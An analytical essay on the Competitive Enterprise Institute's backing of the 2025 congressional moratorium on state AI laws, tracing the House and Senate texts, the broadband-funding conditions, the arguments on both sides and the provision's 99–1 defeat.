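# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's support for the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

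## The moratorium provision and the organisation that backed it

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at artificial intelligence (AI). The Senate reworked the clause, which became known as the moratorium, in June and voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. The moratorium was a response to a surge in AI legislation. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the measure, put the number of AI-related bills introduced in the United States in the first five months of 2025 at more than 1,000, most of them in state legislatures. Supporters feared that a single company would have to obey a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that campaigns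 against regulation, was one of those supporters.

### The Competitive Enterprise Institute

Fred L. Smith Jr. founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in March 1984. According to CEI's *It All Started in the Kitchen*, its first offices were in the kitchen he shared with his wife Fran, and in the early months he spent far more than he raised. Smith remained president until 2013. CEI's *Our Mission* gives the organisation's purpose as reforming "America's unaccountable regulatory state" and describes CEI as a non-partisan, tax-exempt institute that takes no government grants or contracts and has no endowment.

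Private donors fund CEI, and outsiders can identify only some of them. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Competitive Enterprise Institute* show $24.2 million in grants from 75 funders between 2021 and 2024. Donors Trust gave the most, $7.6 million, and Vanguard Charitable gave $5.5 million. Both are donor-advised funds, which let people contribute money and recommend where it goes, so the filings name the fund rather than the original donor. The Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust gave $1.9 million each. For comparison, Impala's *Competitive Enterprise Institute* puts the annual operating budget at about $9.1 million in 2025. ExxonMobil gave at least $2.1 million from 1997 and reportedly stopped in 2006, according to DeSmog's *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)*, a critical profile.

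Technology companies have also given CEI money, though the public record is thin. The New York Times obtained the program of a CEI gala that listed Google and Amazon among the sponsors, and CEI confirmed that it was genuine, according to the newspaper's *Following the Money That Undermines Climate Science*. A brochure for CEI's 2018 dinner offered reception sponsorships at $40,000 and $50,000, which suggests what a large sponsor might pay, but the amounts Google and Amazon gave are not known from these documents. Grantable's totals would not show them either, because companies do not file the form on which the totals are based. CEI has therefore accepted money from firms with a direct interest in AI rules. This does not show that the money influenced anything CEI published in 2025, and CEI's hostility to regulation is older than either company.

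Most of CEI's writing on AI is by Jessica Melugin, who directs its Center for Technology and Innovation, and Clyde Wayne Crews, its Fred L. Smith Fellow in Regulatory Studies. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute website, the center aims to persuade the public and policymakers that new technology usually leaves people "safer, healthier, and happier", while regulation usually has the reverse effect. CEI's position on AI applies a general view that it held long before it commented on AI. Melugin and Crews sign their own articles, which are weaker evidence of the institute's position than statements CEI issues in its own name.

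### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. The moratorium was express preemption, meaning that the statute's text would have specified which laws states could not enforce.

Congress usually preempts state law to replace it with a federal rule. The moratorium included no such rule, and people disagreed about how unusual that was. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a critical account of the lobbying, treated it as almost unprecedented. Frazier and Thierer pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain state and local taxes on internet access and online commerce without creating a federal tax. The act is a real but narrow precedent, since it dealt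 only with taxes. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, raised a constitutional doubt, telling Bracy, an editor at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the clause was in tension with *Murphy v. NCAA*, a Supreme Court decision that limits Congress's power to give orders to state governments.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill so that it could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and Republicans had a majority but fewer than 60 seats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures, avoids the 60-vote requirement.

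Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions without a real budgetary purpose. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule, and the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises the presiding officer on whether the objection is sound. If it is, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable to two of the rule's six tests, which exclude provisions that have no effect on the federal budget and those whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. Supporters could argue that the clause belonged to a $500 million spending program, or that a single national market would raise tax revenue. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found the House's ban clearly incompatible with the rule.

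### The House text

The moratorium first appeared on Sunday, May 11, 2025, when staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a draft two days before the committee met to vote on it. Section 43201 of the *Committee Print* (2025) began by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI, and set out the moratorium in subsection (c).

The moratorium barred states, cities and counties from enforcing AI laws for ten years from the day the bill took effect, though legislatures could still pass them. It covered existing and new laws regulating AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The draft defined a model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, and a system as more or less any tool that runs wholly or partly on AI. The definition of an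 automated decision system was the broadest, covering any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. This would include a credit score built on ordinary statistics.

A "rule of construction" then listed what states could go on enforcing:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it;
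- laws that streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so as to speed AI's adoption;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, for instance), unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it equally on comparable non-AI systems;
- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

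A generally applicable law, such as a consumer protection or civil rights statute, covers AI without singling it out. Frazier and Thierer read the third item as a separate and crucial exception that would keep such statutes in force. But the items are joined by "and", so on a literal reading a law must satisfy all of them, and few consumer protection statutes have helping AI as their primary purpose. A court might still have spared these statutes, either by holding that a general statute does not "regulate" AI or by applying the presumption against preemption, under which judges read unclear federal statutes in favour of state authority. The protection for general laws therefore depended more on interpretation than supporters acknowledged.

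In committee, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. It failed, and the communications part of the bill advanced by 29 votes to 24 (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). The wording changed before the full House voted. The U.S. Congress' *Comparative Print* merges the old and new versions line by line, and the text Congress published after passage adds one more phrase, about whose laws the ban covers.

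| | Committee draft, May 11 | Text the House passed, May 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state law does | "regulating" AI | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI |
| Which AI | No limit | AI "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Whose law | "any law or regulation" | Any law or regulation "of that State or a political subdivision thereof" |
| Meaning of "AI system" | Lists "software" and "application" | Drops both words |
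| Criminal law | No exemption | Exempts provisions whose violation "carries a criminal penalty" |

The criminal exemption was the most important change. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and addressed enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The wording that specified whose laws the ban covered meant that a state could still enforce federal statutes against AI companies. The reference to interstate commerce tied the ban to an area where Congress has clear power, but it excluded little because almost any commercial AI product crosses state lines. Dropping "software" probably changed little too, because the definition of a model still began with a software component.

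Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the measure. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists the state laws at stake, including Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, California's rules on disclosing training data, Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and local bans on rent-setting algorithms. According to the summary, state privacy laws would mostly survive but lose their provisions on automated profiling. The exemption for criminal laws would still let prosecutors charge someone who spread a sexually explicit deepfake, but many of the civil statutes that let victims sue would be unenforceable. Cantwell thought the clause might also reach other laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from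 imitation.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, but it never voted on the moratorium by itself. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the moratorium struck in the Rules Committee. In *House Report 119-113*, the committee sent the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which bars amendments there. The narrow vote is therefore poor evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium, which was one item in a bill about taxes and spending.

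### The Senate version and the broadband money

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5 that replaced the House's direct ban with a funding condition. Roll Call (2025) reported that it offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal grant program for internet connections in underserved areas, but only to states that paused their AI rules. A state could in principle refuse the money and keep its rules. The condition also helped with the Byrd rule, because a state's decision about its AI laws would now determine whether it received federal money.

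On June 11, Democrats on the committee asked Cruz to hold a markup, the session at which members debate and amend a text, before the provision went to the floor. On Saturday, June 21, the parliamentarian advised that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, so it could pass with a simple majority (Hendrix, 2025, *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*). The decision, announced by Senate Budget Committee Democrats, surprised people on both sides. Jason Van Beek, who had been a Senate aide for two decades and was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Obsolete that he had never seen anything like it. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the moratorium was wise or constitutional.

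By then the argument had moved to a much larger sum, the $42.45 billion that the federal government had committed to the states through BEAD before the moratorium was proposed. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) noted on June 6 that Cruz's text would let the Commerce Department take back some of that money from states that regulated AI. On June 25, Cruz published a revised text that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described the $500 million program as "optional" and said it would not affect a participating state's technology-neutral laws. Cruz maintained that the conditions applied only to the new money.

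Cantwell answered with a clause-by-clause reading of the text in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The new $500 million was just 1.2 percent of the existing fund, but Cantwell argued that it exposed the whole fund to the AI condition. One clause let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, cancel commitments it had already made to states and attach the condition when it committed the money again. Another stopped states from passing funds on to the companies that would build the networks until the states had certified that they would comply. That clause covered money obligated "under this section", which Cantwell took to mean the entire BEAD statute.

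Her example was Utah, which had an AI disclosure law in force and $317 million in BEAD money committed to it, but had not yet signed the money over to any internet provider. She read the provision as requiring Utah to stop enforcing that law or have the $317 million frozen, even if the state never sought money from the new fund. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, had given Axios (2025) the same reading two days before Cruz published the text.

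On Thursday, June 26, according to Obsolete, the parliamentarian reopened her decision, and the text changed again so that a state would put its older BEAD money at risk only if it accepted some of the new money. This change favours the critics' reading of the earlier draft, since it would hardly have been needed if that draft had plainly protected the $42.45 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee then announced in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that the parliamentarian had "once again" found the provision in order.

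After the change, Cruz could fairly call the program optional. But a state that accepted even a small share of the $500 million would have risked losing its whole BEAD allotment if it later enforced an AI law. The pressure would also have varied between states. Obsolete observed that Montana and New York stood to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's came to 22 percent of its state budget and New York's to 0.3 percent.

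## CEI's case against a patchwork of state AI laws

In January 2025, months before the moratorium appeared, CEI published an agenda for the new Congress. Its chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), urged members to "consider ways to pre-empt" states that pass "sweeping anti-innovation laws". CEI made this recommendation in its own name. It was more modest than the moratorium because it objected only to sweeping laws and proposed no ten-year ban.

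Jessica Melugin, a CEI director, wrote about the moratorium itself soon after the May 22 House vote, in the Washington Examiner article *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Her article contains most of the supporters' case: states had about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending, AI is interstate commerce, and dozens of differing rulebooks would burden American companies competing with China. But she mostly attributed these arguments to "proponents", and the one supporter she quoted was Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. She also reported objections from California's governor, 35 California legislators and 40 state attorneys general. The article shows which arguments Melugin thought worth reporting, but not that CEI endorsed them.

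It also has some inaccuracies. Melugin quoted the ban from the committee draft, whose wording the House had since changed. She relayed the California legislators' fear that the ban would hamper enforcement against AI-generated child pornography, but did not mention the new exemption for laws that carry criminal penalties. She also wrote that the moratorium aimed to establish "a uniform federal framework", although it contained no federal rules for AI companies.

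### Bills introduced and laws enacted

Melugin's figure of 1,000 combined enacted and pending measures, and very few of them were enacted. Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) gave separate numbers in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (2025). Legislatures had adopted or enacted just over 75 of the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced so far in 2025, or about 7 percent. In 2024 they enacted 84 of some 500, about 17 percent. The 2025 count may overstate the number of binding laws, since "adopted" usually refers to resolutions, which seldom oblige a company to do anything.

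NCSL opposed the moratorium in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which NCSL (2025) announced on May 14. But people who favoured preemption also used its figures. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites a later NCSL count of about 100 measures in 38 states, which it dates to July 2025. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which opposed preemption, took its total from a Vanderbilt University database that held 1,065 state bills active in 2025 as of August 11. It likewise found that very few had become law.

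Few of the remaining bills were about to pass. Most legislatures had already finished their sessions for the year, according to *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025), a survey by the law firm Jenner & Block. So when supporters such as the Consumer Choice Center wrote of "fifty sets of rules" in *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, they were describing a possible future more than the law in mid-2025.

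Supporters still had a case. State legislatures had approved about 160 measures in a year and a half, and Melugin counted 42 AI laws that California alone enacted between 2015 and 2024. A single broad statute can also cost a company more than dozens of narrow ones, so the number of laws can understate the burden as well as overstate it. The number of bills kept growing. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* put it at more than 1,500 by March 2026 and warned that states were copying one another's worst ideas. Gorecki, Chun and Singer, lawyers who advise companies, also wrote in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (May 2025) that a patchwork was "quickly taking shape".

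Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, disagreed. She told the same reporter as Canada that the states had produced a "laundry list of targeted rules" for the market's worst actors, which was "very far from a patchwork". Whether she was right depends on how far the laws overlapped. Narrow laws on different subjects are not a patchwork in the supporters' sense, because a company has a problem only when several states regulate the same product differently. Supporters rarely offered anything more detailed than a count of bills, which does not measure overlap.

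### Interstate commerce without federal rules

A developer in California can release a model to users in every state on the same day. Supporters reasoned that Congress, which has constitutional power over commerce among the states, should decide how to govern it. Melugin wrote that the moratorium would make Congress "the sole regulator of AI". The National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) compared the situation to the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, under which each state made its own trade rules. It quoted James Madison's complaint to Thomas Jefferson that separate regulations were more likely to set the states "by the ears", or at odds, than to achieve their common object.

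This argument is good evidence that Congress has the power to regulate AI, but a much weaker reason for it to block state laws without passing its own. Cars and food also cross state lines, and states regulate both alongside the federal government. Madison's remedy was to let Congress make commercial rules of its own.

Critics focused on this gap. On June 27 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) that freezing state rules without federal protections to replace them would endanger the public and democracy. The 40 attorneys general called a broad moratorium "irresponsible" while Congress was failing to act, in a letter quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

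Supporters had two replies, which do not fit together well. One was that a pause would give Congress time. A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, said in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* (2025) that Polis was "generally supportive" of a moratorium so that Congress could create "a true 50-state solution". CEI, by contrast, told Congress in its agenda to resist sweeping AI legislation, create no AI agency and rely on existing regulatory frameworks. On that view, the lack of new federal rules is an advantage of the moratorium.

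Polis's hope also looks optimistic given Congress's record on privacy. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*, from July 2025, reported that disputes over preemption and people's right to sue had blocked a comprehensive federal privacy law, while states went ahead with their own. A ten-year ban on state enforcement might have made Congress even slower, because companies would have had less reason to ask for a national standard. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, later suggested a more gradual approach, in which Congress could start with national security risks and perhaps transparency, then revisit the division of responsibilities as it learned more. It considered universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now".

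### Compliance costs and small firms

Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed. Suppose that reading one state's AI statute, testing a product against it and keeping the required records costs $50,000. That is 5 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $1 million and 0.005 percent for one that brings in $1 billion. Each additional state with different requirements widens the gap. The July article in the Washington Examiner gave the supporters' conclusion that a patchwork would protect the large technology companies the government was suing as monopolists, because new competitors could not afford to comply.

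CEI also warned in its January agenda that licensing and other mandatory approval of AI models would "disproportionately inhibit startups, open source developers, and smaller companies". Such requirements would burden small firms even if every state adopted the same ones, so the warning is not evidence that differences between states are the problem.

Kak called the concern for startups a "smokescreen". In a joint statement, Kak and Myers-West said the state rules were reasonable, targeted and easy to administer, and that many covered "patently unsafe" uses of AI. Legislators can also exempt small firms. Colorado's AI Act, the broadest of the state laws at issue, exempted many employers and other AI users with fewer than 50 staff from some paperwork, but gave small developers no such general exemption.

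Jenner & Block still expected "uneven compliance burdens" and noted that companies would have to keep track of changing laws, which costs money even before any bill passes. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, added the products and investments that a company gives up when it spends money on compliance. These costs are real but hard to observe, and Levine's argument draws on research into regulation and innovation more generally.

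The small-firm argument is therefore convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In its agenda, CEI asked that anyone proposing an AI regulation first show "an actual, measurable problem" and then rank the alternatives by cost-effectiveness and net benefit. That standard is also useful for judging the moratorium, whose supporters did not show that it was better than obvious alternatives such as exemptions for small firms or a common model law. CEI might answer that the burden of proof belongs to those who want to regulate, but the moratorium would have set aside laws that elected legislatures had passed.

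### Competition with China

CEI's argument about China builds on its argument about costs, since Chinese developers would gain if state laws slowed American ones. In its agenda, CEI said that overly restrictive rules, written for hypothetical worst cases, would put American companies at a disadvantage to "foreign adversaries like China". Thierer told Melugin that the country should avoid "shooting our own innovators in the foot at the starting line". Writing in Lawfare in May, he and Kevin Frazier had already quoted Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who thought that winning meant not regulating "like Europe or California".

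The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington security think tank, later disputed the premise. Its paper on a subsequent executive order, *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, found "little evidence to date" that state laws had much effect on the pace of AI development. CSIS also warned that Americans already distrusted AI, and that removing state protections before federal ones existed could make them slower to adopt it while China was investing heavily in adoption.

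State laws also usually apply to whatever a company sells in the state, so a Chinese firm with customers in Colorado would have the same duties as an American one. American firms would be at a disadvantage only if compliance at home used up money or time that their Chinese rivals could spend on research. That could happen, and CSIS accepted that fragmentation would probably become a bigger problem without a federal standard. In 2025, though, supporters were predicting this harm and had not measured it. The China argument therefore depends on the evidence about compliance costs. It gives more reason to worry about those costs but little further evidence of them.

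### Known harms and the example of a hiring tool

The state attorneys general wanted to go on protecting people from what they called "known harms", according to a Reuters passage included in the Tech Oversight Project's *ROUNDUP* (2025). In *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025), Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, called the provision a major step backwards. The article was based on a letter signed by legislators from several other states, including Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of Colorado's AI Act.

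Supporters answered that AI would remain subject to generally applicable laws. The R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* listed statutes on unfair practices, civil rights and defective products. It cited the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that existing state laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Gorecki and colleagues, who were not campaigning for the moratorium, also read the committee draft as leaving neutral laws of general applicability unaffected.

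A company that sells software for scoring job applicants to customers in Colorado and several other states illustrates both sides' concerns. Colorado's AI Act, which Polis signed in 2024, requires the developer of such software and the employers who use it to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The developer must also tell employers about the software's risks. Employers must tell applicants that they are using it and, with some exceptions for small employers, assess its impact.

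The House text would have stopped Colorado from enforcing any of these duties for ten years. The exemption for laws that treat AI like other technology would not have covered them, because they apply specifically to AI. The exemption for laws with criminal penalties would not have covered them either, because the state attorney general enforces the act through civil actions. Colorado could still have enforced its general discrimination laws, which apply whether or not AI is involved.

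| Duty | Where it comes from | Effect of the House text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and employer take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Colorado's AI Act | Colorado could not enforce it for ten years |
| Developer explains the tool's risks; employer assesses its impact and notifies applicants | Colorado's AI Act | Colorado could not enforce it for ten years |
| Employer does not discriminate in hiring, with or without software | Federal civil rights law | None, because the ban covered only state and local laws |
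| Employer does not discriminate in hiring, with or without software | Colorado's general anti-discrimination law | Probably none, though a literal reading of the exemptions put it in doubt |

Supporters were right that biased hiring would have stayed illegal. But an applicant unfairly rejected by software would have had to discover the bias herself, perhaps without knowing that the employer had used software. Colorado's act was meant to reveal such problems early and to place a duty on the developer, whereas ordinary employment law applies mainly to employers. The attorneys general therefore had good grounds to call existing law an incomplete substitute.

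The moratorium would have saved the company something, but less than talk of fifty state rulebooks suggests. IAPP described Colorado's act as the first of its kind in the country, so the company would have had no comparable duties in most other states. The moratorium would have helped the company more by protecting it from slightly different versions of Colorado's act in other states.

Colorado's act was not yet in force when Congress debated the moratorium. Most of it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Polis had issued a statement explaining his approval when he signed it, and legislators reportedly planned to study and perhaps revise it. By September 2025 Colorado had postponed the start, though the law was still due to take effect in 2026, according to Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. In October 2026 Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate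 AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's rules. The delay gives some support to CEI's view that states were legislating too hastily, but it also shows that a state can reconsider its own law without Congress suspending those of other states.

### Limited government and the power of the states

Some conservatives defended the states, as might be expected of a group that distrusts federal power. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, objected that Congress would keep states from enforcing "commonsense safeguards". He was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that shares much of CEI's hostility to federal regulation.

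Clyde Wayne Crews saw an "unavoidable tension" between preventing undue interference with interstate commerce and preserving states as "laboratories that allow opting out and voting with one's feet". He described it in *Trump's AI order*, a signed post on CEI's blog on December 15, 2025, after the moratorium had failed. CEI's January agenda had not discussed this conflict. Crews wanted Congress to block "inappropriate state meddling" and add almost no rules of its own. The best federal law, he wrote, would mostly specify that "the federal government cannot regulate AI".

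Crews feared that Congress would follow preemption with AI rules of its own. He thought federal rules could turn out worse than some state ones, since people can at least leave a state, and he considered "clean preemption" the best option but probably unattainable. This position is coherent if the aim is less regulation from any government, because preemption can remove state rules but also prepare the way for federal ones. By that standard, the House text came close to what Crews wanted, except that it funded AI at the Commerce Department, and he wanted federal agencies to use less AI.

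The position is harder to defend as federalism. Under a national ban, people who wanted more regulation could not have voted with their feet by moving to a state with stronger protections. A supporter could reply that this freedom was already limited, because if a developer cannot cheaply build a separate product for California, California's rules affect people in Texas who never voted for them. That argument justifies preempting laws with large effects outside the state, but not suspending a city's rules for the software its own agencies use, which the House text could also have done. CEI's January recommendation, which focused on sweeping laws, was closer to this narrower principle than the moratorium was.

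## Coalition work, the Senate vote and CEI's response

### The joint letters of 2025

On its technology page, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) lists "coalition activity" first among the methods it credits for its influence on technology policy. But other groups organised the coalitions in the moratorium fight, and no known joint letter on the moratorium from May or June 2025 has CEI's name on it.

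The earliest of the supporters' letters had a single signer. On May 28, Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group that opposes restrictive AI rules, asked Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer, along with Cruz and Cantwell, to adopt the House's language. Its chairman, Perry Metzger, wrote that the clause would keep "new AI-specific state laws from taking effect". His description understated the clause, which also covered existing laws.

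The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) organised a much larger letter, dated June 9 and addressed to Thune and Schumer. Five other national trade associations and more than 150 state and local business groups signed it, asking for the full ten-year moratorium. They argued that companies prefer to sell one product nationwide and will build it to satisfy the states that regulate, so those states' rules would also affect people in states that chose not to regulate. In a June 27 letter published by U.S. Black Chambers (2025), a group of business organisations urged "lawmakers" to keep the provision. They compared AI with privacy and cybersecurity, where they thought fragmented rules had already burdened small firms.

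Cruz's staff also compiled the Senate Commerce Committee's June 2025 *List of Supporting Organizations*, which has 41 entries, including Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Cato Institute. CEI is not on the list, but neither is the R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer was one of the moratorium's most active advocates. The list was plainly incomplete, so CEI's absence is poor evidence that CEI had doubts.

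CEI supported the moratorium in *A light in the darkness*, a post on its blog written while the measure was in the House committee's text. The post opens with the hope that "the joy of federal preemption may soon be upon us". It welcomes the ten-year ban as a "much-needed boon" to American efforts against China and as a proper use of Congress's constitutional power. It also calls the enacted and pending state bills a "regulatory hellscape", though few of them had become law. Supporting the ban went well beyond the January agenda, in which CEI had objected only to sweeping state laws. A blog post carries less weight than a formal policy statement, but CEI pointed readers to this one again in December 2025, when it responded to a presidential order on the same subject.

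The moratorium's supporters disagreed about what Congress should do after blocking state AI laws. CEI wanted no sweeping federal AI law, but some others were more open to regulation. In statements that the Senate Commerce Committee collected, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that "we need smart AI regulation" and that a pause would help Congress get it right. The National Retail Federation acknowledged that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI".

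### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Four Republican senators had vocally opposed the moratorium since the Senate took up the budget bill. One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had worked for years on children's privacy and online safety. In the last days of June, she negotiated a new version with Cruz. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, the new version cut the pause from ten years to five and made exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. It kept the link to federal broadband money.

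A state law qualified for the exceptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A coalition of more than 130 child-safety and consumer organisations argued that this condition made the compromise worse than it looked, because states would have to prove that their laws met it. Cantwell's staff published the coalition's objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which also announced that she had filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

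If a state required companion chatbot companies to check users' ages and block sexual conversations with minors, the law would concern child safety and so fall within the exception's subject matter. But it would also impose the cost of age checks on AI companies in particular. A company could call that burden disproportionate, and the state might not learn whether it could safely enforce the law until a court had ruled. A general child-protection statute would have been easier to defend. The test was therefore hardest on laws written specifically for AI, which most needed an exception.

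Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a floor speech on the morning of July 1, she said that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". Her complaint undercut the argument that a pause would give Congress time to act, since by her account Congress had already failed to use the time it had.

### The vote of July 1

Blackburn and Cantwell then jointly proposed the amendment to strike the moratorium, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*. It reached the floor early on Tuesday, July 1, during a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", the series of amendment votes held before the Senate passes a budget bill. The amendment passed 99 to 1, and Cruz voted to remove the provision he had defended for a month. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

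The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, and President Trump signed it the next day.

The 99 votes overstate the opposition to preemption. Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* quotes the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, as saying that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the provision's remaining supporters could gain little by voting for it. Melugin had earlier written, in her first Washington Examiner article on the moratorium, that Senate leaders cared most about making the 2017 tax cuts permanent and might give up the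 moratorium to win over a senator who disliked it. The 51–50 result shows how few votes the leaders could spare, but not that they made such a trade.

### CEI's reaction to the defeat

CEI does not appear to have issued a statement on the vote. The closest thing to a reaction is Melugin's July 18 article in the Washington Examiner. She reported that the moratorium's advocates were "regrouping" and planning another push in Congress, and she credited the defeat to labour groups, state officials and advocates for children's privacy. She did not defend the moratorium or ask for its return. She wrote that Congress would have to act "proactively with its plan" if it wanted to stop the states, and warned that, with midterm elections approaching, it could stall on AI as it had on privacy.

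Melugin's own preference shows in the Washington Examiner article, where she called Jim Harper's position a "principled approach". Harper, of AEI, had argued that AI should not be regulated at any level of government because "artificial intelligence" is "a marketing term, not a technology". He wanted the law to punish bad outcomes whatever tools produced them. His point about definitions also counts against the moratorium, because the House text relied on a very broad definition of AI to determine which state laws it blocked.

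Other supporters were less restrained. The Foundation for American Innovation's *When Will Congress Support Trump's AI Agenda?* (2025), a commentary from a think tank friendly to the technology industry, urged Congress in August to revive the provision right after the summer recess. It also complained that the moratorium had been "quietly stripped" from the bill, although the Senate had removed it in a 99–1 roll-call vote. Among opponents, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) called the provision "undemocratic and unprecedented" and a gift to the tech industry.

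Melugin drew a practical lesson closer to that of one of the opponents she quoted than to the Foundation for American Innovation's. That opponent, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". Melugin likewise expected the next debate to be about a federal framework. *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*, published by the Reason Foundation, the free-market group behind Reason magazine, suggested instead that the narrower Senate compromise might be a politically viable model.

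### A second attempt and the December order

Melugin was more direct when she spoke for herself. Later in July the White House released its AI Action Plan, a programme for speeding up AI development, and she discussed it on a radio show. According to *White House AI Strategy Garners Praise and Caution From Tech Policy Expert*, published by Chicago's Morning Answer, she welcomed the plan as a "course correction" but thought its main omission was federal preemption. "Only the big guys can afford to comply with 50 different rulebooks," she said. She also opposed federal efforts to certify AI systems as unbiased, and preferred to "let users decide what they trust". In an August article, *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, she predicted close scrutiny of how the administration defined "ideological neutrality".

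In October, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for views on reforming AI regulation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) filed comments that it said represented "the views of CEI as an organization". In them, it agreed with the office that overregulation could hinder useful AI.

Republicans in Congress tried again in the autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. This version also lacked federal rules to replace the state laws, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). By December 5 the House Republican leadership had left preemption out of the bill, which Majority Leader Steve Scalise said was not the "best place" for it. The Institute for Law & AI observed that a growing number of politicians had turned against eliminating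 state AI laws and replacing them "with nothing".

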